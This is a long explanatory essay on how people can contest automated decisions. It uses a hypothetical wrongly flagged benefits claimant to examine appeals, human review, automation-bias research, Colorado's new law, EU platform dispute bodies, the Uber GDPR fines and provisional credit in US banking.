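Suppose the benefits agency opens a phone line for households that think the AI has flagged them wrongly. The AI flags about 250 households a week, of which 37 or 38 are eligible. If 30% of the eligible households and 5% of the others call, the line gets about 22 calls a week. Then a faulty data feed adds 75 wrong flags a week, and calls rise to about 44.

The agency could agree to stop all automated suspensions whenever it gets 35 calls in a week. If households call independently of one another, ordinary chance would trigger this about once in three years, while the fault would have a 93% chance of triggering it in the first week. (An organised campaign could set it off too, which is one reason for a quick review.)

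During the stop, an independent reviewer and a team of caseworkers have two days to check 50 recent flags. The AI restarts if no more than 10 are wrong. At its usual error rate of 15%, the AI would pass this test 88% of the time. With the fault, about 35% of flags are wrong, and it would pass less than 2% of the time. If nobody finishes the review, the AI stays off, so the agency has a good reason to provide the staff.

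A needless stop costs much less than letting a real fault run for another week. Over two working days, the agency would postpone about 100 suspensions, 85 of them justified, and pay those 85 households up to $67 extra each. It would never recover 40% of that money, or about $2,300. The checks, at $80 a case as before, would cost another $4,000. Each extra week of the fault would wrongly suspend 75 households and do $2,000 of harm to each, or $150,000 in total.

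All of this depends on people calling. If only 5% of wrongly flagged households knew about the line and dared to use it, the fault would add about four calls a week to a normal total of 12 or 13, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Stopping the AI prevents further suspensions, but households it has already cut off stay without money until someone reconsiders their cases.

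## Appeals and meaningful human review

Most appeals start inside the organisation that made the decision. It already holds the file and can put a mistake right quickly, and the person appealing does not need a lawyer. Suppose the benefits agency's AI flags Dana Reed, a mother of two, because a payroll database lists a Dana Reed with a warehouse job that she never declared. The job belongs to another woman with the same name. The agency stops her payments, and her appeal then has six steps:

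1. The agency gives its reasons. "Inconsistent information" leaves Reed guessing, but "an undeclared job since March" is something she can disprove.
2. It shows her the data it used, including the payroll entry and who supplied it.
3. She sends new evidence, such as bank statements with no warehouse wages.
4. A reviewer who did not make the original decision considers both sides.
5. The reviewer upholds, changes or overturns the suspension and explains why.
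6. The agency carries out the result, which may mean restarting payments and paying what it withheld.

A failure at an early step can ruin the later ones. If Reed never learns about the warehouse, she may send only proof of her address, and even a patient and fair reviewer could then uphold the suspension.

### Disputing a decision or adapting to it

An explanation can help people contest a decision or get a better one next time. Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish these two uses in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. In their example of the second, which researchers call recourse, a job applicant learns that one more internship would have earned her an interview. She can accept the decision and look for an internship. Someone who contests a decision, however, says it was wrong and wants the deployer to revoke it.

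Confusing the two can do harm. If an agency told an eligible family that fewer flights would have kept them off its list, it would be advising them to give up lawful holidays to satisfy a faulty system. Deployers may still prefer this sort of explanation, because they can give it without admitting error or providing anything people could use against them.

### What proves an error

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined whether standard explanations give people enough to overturn a decision. They tested three popular methods with mathematical proofs rather than with users:

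- A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to someone's data that would have reversed the decision.
- LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around that person's data, to show which way each factor pushes the result.
- Anchors finds a few facts that are nearly always enough to produce the same result for similar people.

Suppose LIME suggests that asking for a bigger loan would improve an applicant's chances. She may well be right that this is a mistake, but the proofs show that even then, she has only established that the model is wrong somewhere near her data, perhaps for a slightly different applicant. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the lender can admit this and still refuse her.

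Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence. The first is that an input was wrong. They want deployers to show people the data used and let them query the model a limited number of times with different data. Reed could then see the warehouse job, remove it and run the model again. If her fraud score drops from 91 to 24, below the agency's cut-off of 80, the agency has to lift the suspension or stop trusting its own model.

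People can also appeal with evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, for example, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The argument for admitting such evidence rests partly on a theorem that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, this is guaranteed only if the decision threshold is 50%. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and approves a group in which 92% would repay. A new document then splits the group into halves with chances of 95% and 89%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, so it makes many more wrong decisions overall, though fewer bad loans. A right to send evidence is still a good idea, because people choose what to send and will seldom include documents that hurt their case.

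The last kind is disagreement between equally accurate models. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, including the random numbers used to start it, so a hundred models with the same overall accuracy may disagree about one applicant. Suppose 70 would refuse her and 30 would approve her. A model picked at random then has a 30% chance of being wrong about her if refusal is correct and a 70% chance if approval is correct, so the chance of error is at least 30%. Freiesleben and colleagues want deployers to disclose this split, since an applicant would otherwise assume that the data supported only one answer.

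But this disclosure would not help Reed. The 30% bound assumes that the inputs are accurate, and a hundred models given the wrong payroll entry would probably all indicate that she had a second job. The agency might present the matching results as confirmation. For people harmed by bad data, such as the families in the child benefit scheme, seeing the inputs is much more valuable than this disclosure.

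Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals could be expensive and expose trade secrets. They reply that if a deployer cannot support a challenge, perhaps it should not automate the decision. This seems right for decisions about a family's main income but would be excessive for a shop's loyalty discount.

### "You would have been approved if..."

The EU's Court of Justice gave counterfactual explanations some support in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to a clear explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that the explanation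 would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

Huang and Grote offer a qualified defence of such explanations. They are cheap, they work with any model, and people can understand them without statistical training, since children learn to think about what might have been between the ages of about five and twelve. However, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about how deployers use them now, because a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find errors in data. The software looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, and that change may not involve the incorrect fact. Reed might be told, correctly, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years, and still know nothing about the warehouse.

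They therefore propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for almost the same thing, so the two proposals are closer than the papers' titles suggest. The limit is sensible because someone who could test unlimited changes could work out which details affect the AI's decision and design a false claim to pass. But testing doesn't much help people who don't know what to test, so the deployer should show them the inputs first.

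### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will give people some of this evidence. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. It covers any system whose output "materially influences" the result, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions. A deployer therefore can't avoid the Colorado law by having an employee sign each decision.

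When such a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to get more information, including the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of the data. The person can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data. This right covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores, so Reed could correct the payroll entry but not the score of 91 that resulted from it.

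The person can also ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
- have training in how to conduct the review
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and main factors

This is a good definition, but the deployer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the Act does not define. The limit does not apply to correcting data. A lender might argue that it cannot afford a two-hour review of a refused $300 loan. If that argument succeeds, people who deal in the smallest sums, who are often the poorest, will get the least review. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the attorney general's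 August draft of the rules would partly prevent this by presuming that review is due for severe, irreversible denials of basic needs. The draft would also bar reviewers from using automated decision-making technology.

The deadlines are long for anyone who depends on a monthly payment. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the August draft would give deployers 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 to finish the review. If Reed received her notice on the thirtieth day and appealed at once, she could wait 75 days for an answer and go without about $2,500. The Act does not require the deployer to keep paying in the meantime.

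Reed might not get even that. The Act excludes activities relating to "technologies used for fraud prevention", and the agency could argue that this covers its fraud flags. The Act defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", and the agency could also dispute whether a public agency qualifies, although the Act expressly covers public benefits. Most hospitals and health insurers are exempt from the main duties, except when they make decisions about employment.

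Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, so a person whom a deployer ignores cannot sue under the Act. Until 2030, a deployer usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can take action. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

### The argument over Colorado's rules

The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January, the day the Act takes effect. Under the August draft from the Colorado Department of Law (2026), a notice that gives "internal standards or policies" as the reason for a decision would be too vague, but one that names the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. If the decision rested on a risk score, the notice would have to disclose the score and identify the data behind it. A deployer that could not explain how its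 system influenced a decision would violate the rules. These requirements would cover the first two steps of Reed's appeal. For the third, the agency would not have to accept further information until she asked for human review.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on the 26th. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The revised draft would presume that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the system's output and the outcome matched it. The Chamber objects that this treats correlation as causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently. The Chamber is right that agreement alone does not prove deference, but the deployer could rebut the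 presumption by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. A proper review would leave such evidence anyway.

The Chamber also wants deployers to disclose categories of data sources instead of names. Reed needs to know which database has the wrong entry, and she could not identify it from a category like "public records." The Chamber would have deployers withhold final scores too, because it fears people could use them to reverse-engineer a model. Limiting queries would protect better against that.

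EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. One individual comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asks for records of what reviewers considered, a modest request that would make hollow reviews much easier to detect. According to Crenshaw, the department plans for now to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

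### California and the EU

California's opt-out regulations cover fewer systems than Colorado's Act. They exempt decisions that a person properly reviews, and they apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's Act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

SB 947, a 2026 California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers and requires a person to check the system's output against other evidence. McNerney's earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, suggested personnel files, work samples and witness interviews as evidence. Unlike in Colorado, the check in SB 947 comes before the dismissal, and the worker does not have to ask for it. That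 suits a decision that immediately costs someone their wages, although the employer still chooses who does the checking.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act offers less than either state. If a deployer uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not entitle anyone to a review or correction.

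Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is outside the chapter of high-risk duties that lawmakers postponed. But that chapter also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and it does not apply to the listed systems until 2 December 2027. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 until then.

### Do reviewers correct the AI?

All these laws assume that a person who reviews an AI's mistake will notice it, but experiments suggest that people often don't. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to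 choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. When the AI strongly favoured candidates of one race, participants chose those candidates up to 90% of the time.

Expertise makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but even experienced reviewers become much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a set of scans with suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

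Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors scored 85% when the chatbot's advice had no errors and 73% when the researchers had planted errors in half of the cases.

People defer to AI even on problems they could check themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant. Access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when its answer was wrong.

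Explanations may not help reviewers spot an AI's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 clinicians. A biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, from 73%. When the model also showed which parts of an X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance.

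The evidence is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. The experiments found no general tendency for people to follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring, but people may still defer too much to both.

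None of the participants in these experiments were hearing appeals, so the results are better evidence about staff who routinely approve an AI's decisions than about staff who handle appeals. A reviewer who has Reed's complaint and bank statements has far more reason to doubt the AI than a radiologist reading a batch of scans, so appeals may well catch a larger share of errors. On the other hand, the reviewer works for the agency and may not want to embarrass a colleague.

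### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, concluded from earlier experiments that human oversight mostly gives false reassurance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the job the policies give them, because they neither judge an algorithm's quality well nor override it at the right times. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame from the agencies and developers that chose them to the frontline staff who use them.

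Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This is close to the group veto that the claimants' panel would hold.

One reply is that people do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a human may also be there to slow a process down, treat people with dignity or take responsibility. They argue that lawmakers should say which job they want done and provide the conditions for it. A kind reviewer who never corrects anything may make a rejection easier to bear, but won't get Reed back the money she needs.

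*How AI Can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) offers a more practical reply, which is to involve humans only on appeal. Reviewers could then spend their time on disputed cases instead of glancing at every one. This answers much of Green's first criticism, because someone who appeals can bring facts that the AI never had. But people who do not appeal would get no human review, so the proposal would be a bad reason for the agency to drop its checks before suspension.

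Green's second criticism applies fully to appeals. An agency whose AI was wrong 60% of the time could defend it by saying that anyone may ask for a review. Green's demand for evidence is therefore worth adopting here, and the agency should have to show that its reviewers correct mistakes before it cites them as a safeguard.

### Two reviews of the same household

Reed's appeal could go very differently depending on how the agency runs it.

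| Step | Hollow review | Sound review |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | "Inconsistent information" | An undeclared warehouse job since March, at $2,900 a month |
| Data | Reed never sees the payroll entry | She gets a copy, with the employer's name and the worker's date of birth |
| New evidence | She sends bank statements, which nobody opens | She sends bank statements and points out that the date of birth is not hers |
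| Reviewer | The caseworker who approved the flag, with six minutes for each appeal | A trained colleague from another team, with up to two hours |
| Method | Sees the score of 91, looks up the payroll entry and finds the job there | Reads Reed's evidence before seeing the score, then phones the warehouse |
| Decision | "We have reviewed your case and our decision is correct" | Overturns the suspension and records which evidence settled it |
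| Effect | Reed stays without payments | Payments restart the next day with arrears, and the agency corrects the entry |

The hollow review had some substance, because a caseworker with authority to overturn the suspension looked at the file and checked a record. But the AI's error came from that same record, so checking it again could not reveal the mistake. Bank statements and a phone call could contradict the database, which is why Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence is useful.

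At $40 an hour, the hollow review costs $4 and the sound one up to $80. Suppose 150 households appeal each month, and the AI wrongly flagged 100 of them. Sound reviews would cost at most $12,000, or $11,400 more than hollow ones. If hollow reviews correct 20% of the errors, about the rate of the least experienced radiologists, and sound ones correct 90%, then 70 more eligible households get their payments back. An appeal comes too late to prevent all of the $2,000 of harm from a wrongful suspension, but even if it prevents only half, the extra $11,400 avoids $70,000 of harm.

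The agency cannot assume that reviewers catch 90% of wrong flags, but it can measure how many they catch. Each month it could mix into their work 40 old files that it knows were wrongly flagged, without telling them which ones. If they catch 36, the agency has good evidence that its appeals work. If they catch 8, the reviewers may need more time or training, or a manager who does not hold overturned decisions against them.

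## Independent appeal bodies, regulators and courts

If the agency's reviewers catch only 8 of the 40 old errors, the agency may accept that result. Dana Reed can't make it train its staff better, and a second appeal to the same office would probably end like the first. She needs someone outside the agency who can see its evidence and make it comply. She could try a dispute body, a regulator or a court.

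| Route | Cost to the risk-bearer | Speed | Access to evidence | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dispute body | Usually little or nothing | Weeks or months | Often only what the deployer sends | Varies, and none in EU disputes with online platforms |
| Regulator | Nothing | Often years | Can demand documents and inspect systems | Can order changes and impose fines, subject to appeal |
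| Court | Lawyers' fees, and perhaps the other side's costs | Days for an emergency order, years for a full case | Can order disclosure | Binding, with penalties for disobedience |

Roughly speaking, the cheap routes are weak or slow, and the strong one costs more than most benefit claimants have.

### Appeals against online platforms

The best figures on outside appeals come from social media, where platforms use software to remove posts and suspend accounts on a scale that staff could not handle. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two levels of appeal. They can ask the platform to reconsider, and it must not leave that decision to software alone. They can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, usually for free, because the platform pays the fees.

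In two years, users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation is wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, but it does mean that platforms found many mistakes in their own decisions after users appealed.

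Platforms turned down the other 115 million or so, and users took very few of them further. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body that covers six platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, received just over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Many users no doubt accepted that they had broken the rules. But Appeals Centre Europe complains in its *Transparency Report* that platforms do too little to tell users that dispute bodies exist.

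About 12,400 of the disputes were eligible. The centre issued 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| The centre reviewed the content and disagreed | 1,714 | 17% |
| The platform sent no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre's headline figure is that it disagreed with platforms 59% of the time when it could review the content. But nearly three-quarters of those reviews were about harmful posts that a platform had left up. The figure was 52% for people whose own posts a platform had removed, and 35% for people with suspended accounts. Reed's position is closest to the suspended users', so 35% is the most relevant figure here, although it comes from fewer than 150 cases.

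### Winning by default

If a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user without seeing it. Users won 88% of the time if these default decisions are counted as reversals. In four-fifths of those wins, the centre had no content to review.

People with suspended accounts were the least likely to get a real review. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 3% of them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied it in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. When the centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, or send the text of the user's profile, which is of little use.

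Some of this may have an innocent explanation. Eder, Russo and colleagues note in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems. But a company that can't find its evidence for closing an account has little basis for insisting that the account stay closed.

A user who wins by default may still not get the account back, because platforms must deal with dispute bodies in good faith but are not bound by their decisions. Appeals Centre Europe often does not learn whether a platform acted. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has better records. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta. Eder and colleagues have an interest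 in the system's success, since two of them work for User Rights and the other three for a company that sells moderation software, but these figures do not make the system look very successful.

Dispute bodies can help even without binding powers. In 36% of the cases that User Rights completed, the platform corrected its decision after hearing the user's side and before any ruling. One platform did this in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%.

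A company faces more serious consequences for ignoring a court. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers it had dismissed for fraud, after Uber failed to contest their claim, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). A default judgment in the Netherlands is binding, though the defendant can ask the court to reopen it.

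### The Uber fine

The largest regulatory case about automated decisions so far also concerns Uber. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The complaint also covered drivers' access to information, for which the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023, and transfers of their data to the United States, for which it fined Uber €290 million in 2024.

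In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a third fine on Uber, of €824,990,000, for decisions that its software made between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings. The software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. No human took part in these decisions, which broke the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber also had not told drivers enough about them. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

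Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The example of detours shows why someone should ask the driver first. Software can detect that the car left the usual route, but it may have no record that the police had closed a road or that the passenger wanted to stop at a pharmacy.

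Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it never automated permanent removals. The authority says some permanent removals were automated, so a court may have to settle what happened as well as what the law requires. Uber adds that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers only one year out of five and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud.

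The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of this, against a legal maximum of 4%. The fine is roughly a week's revenue, enough for a board to take seriously. But Uber may never pay all of it. PPC Land cites an analysis that found courts have annulled, or companies are challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

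### What the drivers received

Administrative fines go to the state, so the 171 complainants receive none of this one, which equals about €4.8 million per complainant. The CNIL informed them of the outcome. Drivers who still use the app benefit from the end of the practice, but those who lost fares in 2018 have to bring a separate claim to recover them.

PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a group claim for compensation, according to Sterling. Newman (2026) reports in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* that Uber's appeals against the fine could take several years. Some drivers could still be waiting for a final ruling more than a decade after the software blocked them.

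Two other drivers, from the UK and Portugal, did better by going to court. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to dismiss them, and held that trade secrets did not excuse it from doing so. Uber did not comply, and that October a court ordered it to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The penalties were for disobeying the order and did not compensate anyone for lost fares, but they still gave drivers more than the complainants will get from an €825 million fine.

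Fines are still useful. The regulator's case dealt with a practice that affected drivers across Europe, while the penalties covered two people, and the complainants did not have to pay for the investigation. A better system would connect the two routes. For example, a regulator that proves a breach could order the company to identify and pay everyone affected, so that 171 people don't have to prove it again.

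### Why groups complain together

The two drivers also had help from the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, which brought their case in support of a drivers' union. Most people who lose an account or a month's benefits could not sensibly sue by themselves. If a lawyer charged Reed $6,000 to recover $2,000 for a wrongful suspension, and she had to pay the fee herself, suing would leave her $4,000 worse off even if she won. If 100 households harmed by the same faulty payroll data shared the cost of a $60,000 case, each would pay $600.

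A group can also find a pattern that its members cannot see individually. One driver blocked for a detour may look dishonest or unlucky, but 171 similar accounts suggest a fault in the system. The GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain for them, so a driver who still depends on Uber doesn't have to confront it alone.

Drivers are now using Dutch law to bring a much larger case about pay. WIE International, a foundation, is suing Uber on behalf of everyone who has driven for it at least once since December 2020 in any of seven countries, including the UK, France and Poland. According to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026), the foundation alleges that Uber breaches the GDPR by using solely automated decisions to set drivers' pay and allocate their work. Richardson's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports the claim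 that affected UK drivers lost an average of £5,300 a year.

Group cases need funding for years, and a settlement that suits most members may be a poor deal for the one who lost the most. Groups can also win most of their disputes without changing much. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech took more than 1,000 reviewed disputes to Appeals Centre Europe and won 68% of them, but the centre knows of only a handful in which the platform removed the post.

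### Courts that stopped a system

Courts can stop a whole system, which no individual appeal can do. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government program that combined records on work, tax, housing, debts and benefits to find people likely to be committing fraud. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods. It did not publish how the model worked or tell people that the model had flagged them.

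Civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued the government over SyRI. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the law left the system too opaque for anyone to check and did not adequately protect people. The ruling ended SyRI, and the government did not appeal.

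The claimants did not have to show how often SyRI was wrong. They could hardly have done so, since the government would not reveal the model, and the court treated that secrecy as part of the problem. In 2018 a judge in Arkansas likewise stopped the state from using an algorithm that had cut home care for disabled people, because officials had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. Arguments about secrecy and procedure help people who cannot inspect the software, but a government may be able to satisfy the court with a better notice or a new law and keep much the same system. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law on combining data to detect crime and fraud, which critics called "Super SyRI".

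A lawsuit is also a slow way to stop harm. The SyRI case took almost two years, and the program's legal basis dated from 2014. Claimants who face immediate harm need a temporary order, which a court can grant before it has heard the whole case.

### When only an official can enforce the law

The groups that challenged SyRI did not need an official's permission to sue, but only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law on automated decisions. One argument for this is that an official can pick the worst offenders, investigate them with powers that no claimant has, and spare companies hundreds of weak lawsuits. But if the official is short of staff or has other priorities, nobody will enforce people's rights under the law. Authorities can be very selective. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, imposed a fine in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to European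 Data Protection Board statistics cited by PPC Land.

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. Anyone with reason to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. Complainants do not have to be personally affected, so an association could complain for claimants who are afraid to. However, the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Under the GDPR, people can go to court if a data protection authority does not handle their complaint or leaves them without news for three months. Article 85 gives complainants neither this right nor compensation.

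Until the Act's postponed high-risk duties start, complaints are more useful against practices the Act already bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, found that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them, so some people who are harmed will get no redress. Its examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Computer Weekly reports that regulators, including the communications regulator Ofcom, have no power to refuse or approve new AI products in advance.

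The committee also criticised how freely developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A claimant might then win against a small deployer that cannot afford to pay and cannot change the model. The committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. It based its findings on testimony and written evidence, and did not estimate how many people go without redress. The government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. A new regulator could close the gaps between existing ones, but people would still need a way to act when the regulator did not.

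### How organisations resist a challenge

An organisation can defeat many challenges without ever winning an argument. It can make the evidence hard to use, as Uber did according to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), which says drivers struggled both to get their data and to make sense of it. In the case of the two dismissed drivers, the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. (ADCU is the drivers' union in that case.)

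A company can also argue that a complaint falls outside the rules. YouTube, for instance, maintains that the Digital Services Act does not cover comments. Another tactic is to leave people unaware that they can take a complaint to a dispute body. In July 2025, a network of these bodies asked TikTok to improve how it tells users about them. TikTok expected to make changes by the end of the year, but had not answered a December reminder when Appeals Centre Europe published its report.

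People sometimes have to sue to get an appeal. California law requires companies like Uber to provide an appeals process for drivers whose accounts they close. Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 workers, sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it had ignored this requirement (Wallace, 2026, *Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*).

Some of these tactics work only because there is no penalty for staying silent, and the benefits agency's rules could change that. Suppose the agency's hollow reviews correct 20 of the 100 wrongful suspensions that households appeal each month. The other 80 households go to an independent board, along with 50 that were not entitled to the money. If the agency sent the board files as rarely as platforms do for suspended accounts, the board could examine about four of the 130 cases.

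Now suppose that a household's payments restart if the agency has not sent its file within 10 days, and continue until it does. Withholding all the files would cost the agency $50,000 a month in payments to the 50 ineligible households, while sending them, at an hour's work each, would cost $5,200. The agency would almost certainly send them, and the board could then decide on the evidence. The board would have to be quicker than Appeals Centre Europe, because over 65 days Reed would go without another $2,100.

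## Reversing decisions, paying compensation and correcting the system

Suppose the independent board rules that Dana Reed was eligible all along. By then she may have paid late fees on her rent and borrowed at a high rate, and another department may have copied the agency's suspicion of fraud into its own files. The ruling alone doesn't undo any of that or stop the AI from confusing other claimants with people who share their names. Repair involves five tasks, and an organisation can do some of them well while neglecting the rest.

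| Task | Who should do it | Signs that nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Interim relief | The deployer, automatically once someone appeals | People lose their homes while waiting for appeals that they win |
| Reversal | The deployer, as soon as anyone finds the error | Someone wins an appeal and still has no money |
| Correcting records passed to others | The deployer tells everyone who received the data, and its supplier corrects the source | Another organisation acts on the same mistake |
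| Compensation | The deployer pays, then recovers the cost from whoever caused the fault | Arrears arrive, but the person still bears the late fees |
| Removing the fault | Whoever controls the faulty part, with an outside check | New people report the same problem |

The deployer has most of the repair work because it holds the files and the person harmed knows who the deployer is. Reed has never heard of the company that built the AI or the one that runs the payroll database.

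### Interim relief in American banking

American banks have had to give customers a form of interim relief for decades. If someone disputes an electronic payment, federal rules called Regulation E set a timetable, which Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, explains:

1. The customer reports the error, by phone or in writing, within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.
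2. The bank starts investigating promptly. It can't insist that the customer first file a police report or take the matter up with the shop.
3. The bank has 10 business days to finish. If it needs longer, it must normally credit the disputed amount to the account, with any interest, and let the customer spend it. This is called provisional credit.
4. With the credit in place, the bank has 45 calendar days from the report, or 90 for some disputes, including those about foreign transfers and debit card purchases in shops.
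5. If the bank finds an error, it corrects it within one business day. If it finds none, it explains why in writing and may take the credit back. For five business days after telling the customer, it must honour cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without overdraft fees.

The customer therefore bears the loss for about two weeks, and then the bank does, except for up to $50 that it may hold back in some cases. The bank must also prove that a disputed payment was authorised. Nobody has to decide whether the customer is poor or deserving enough for help, and a slow investigation ties up the bank's money instead of the customer's.

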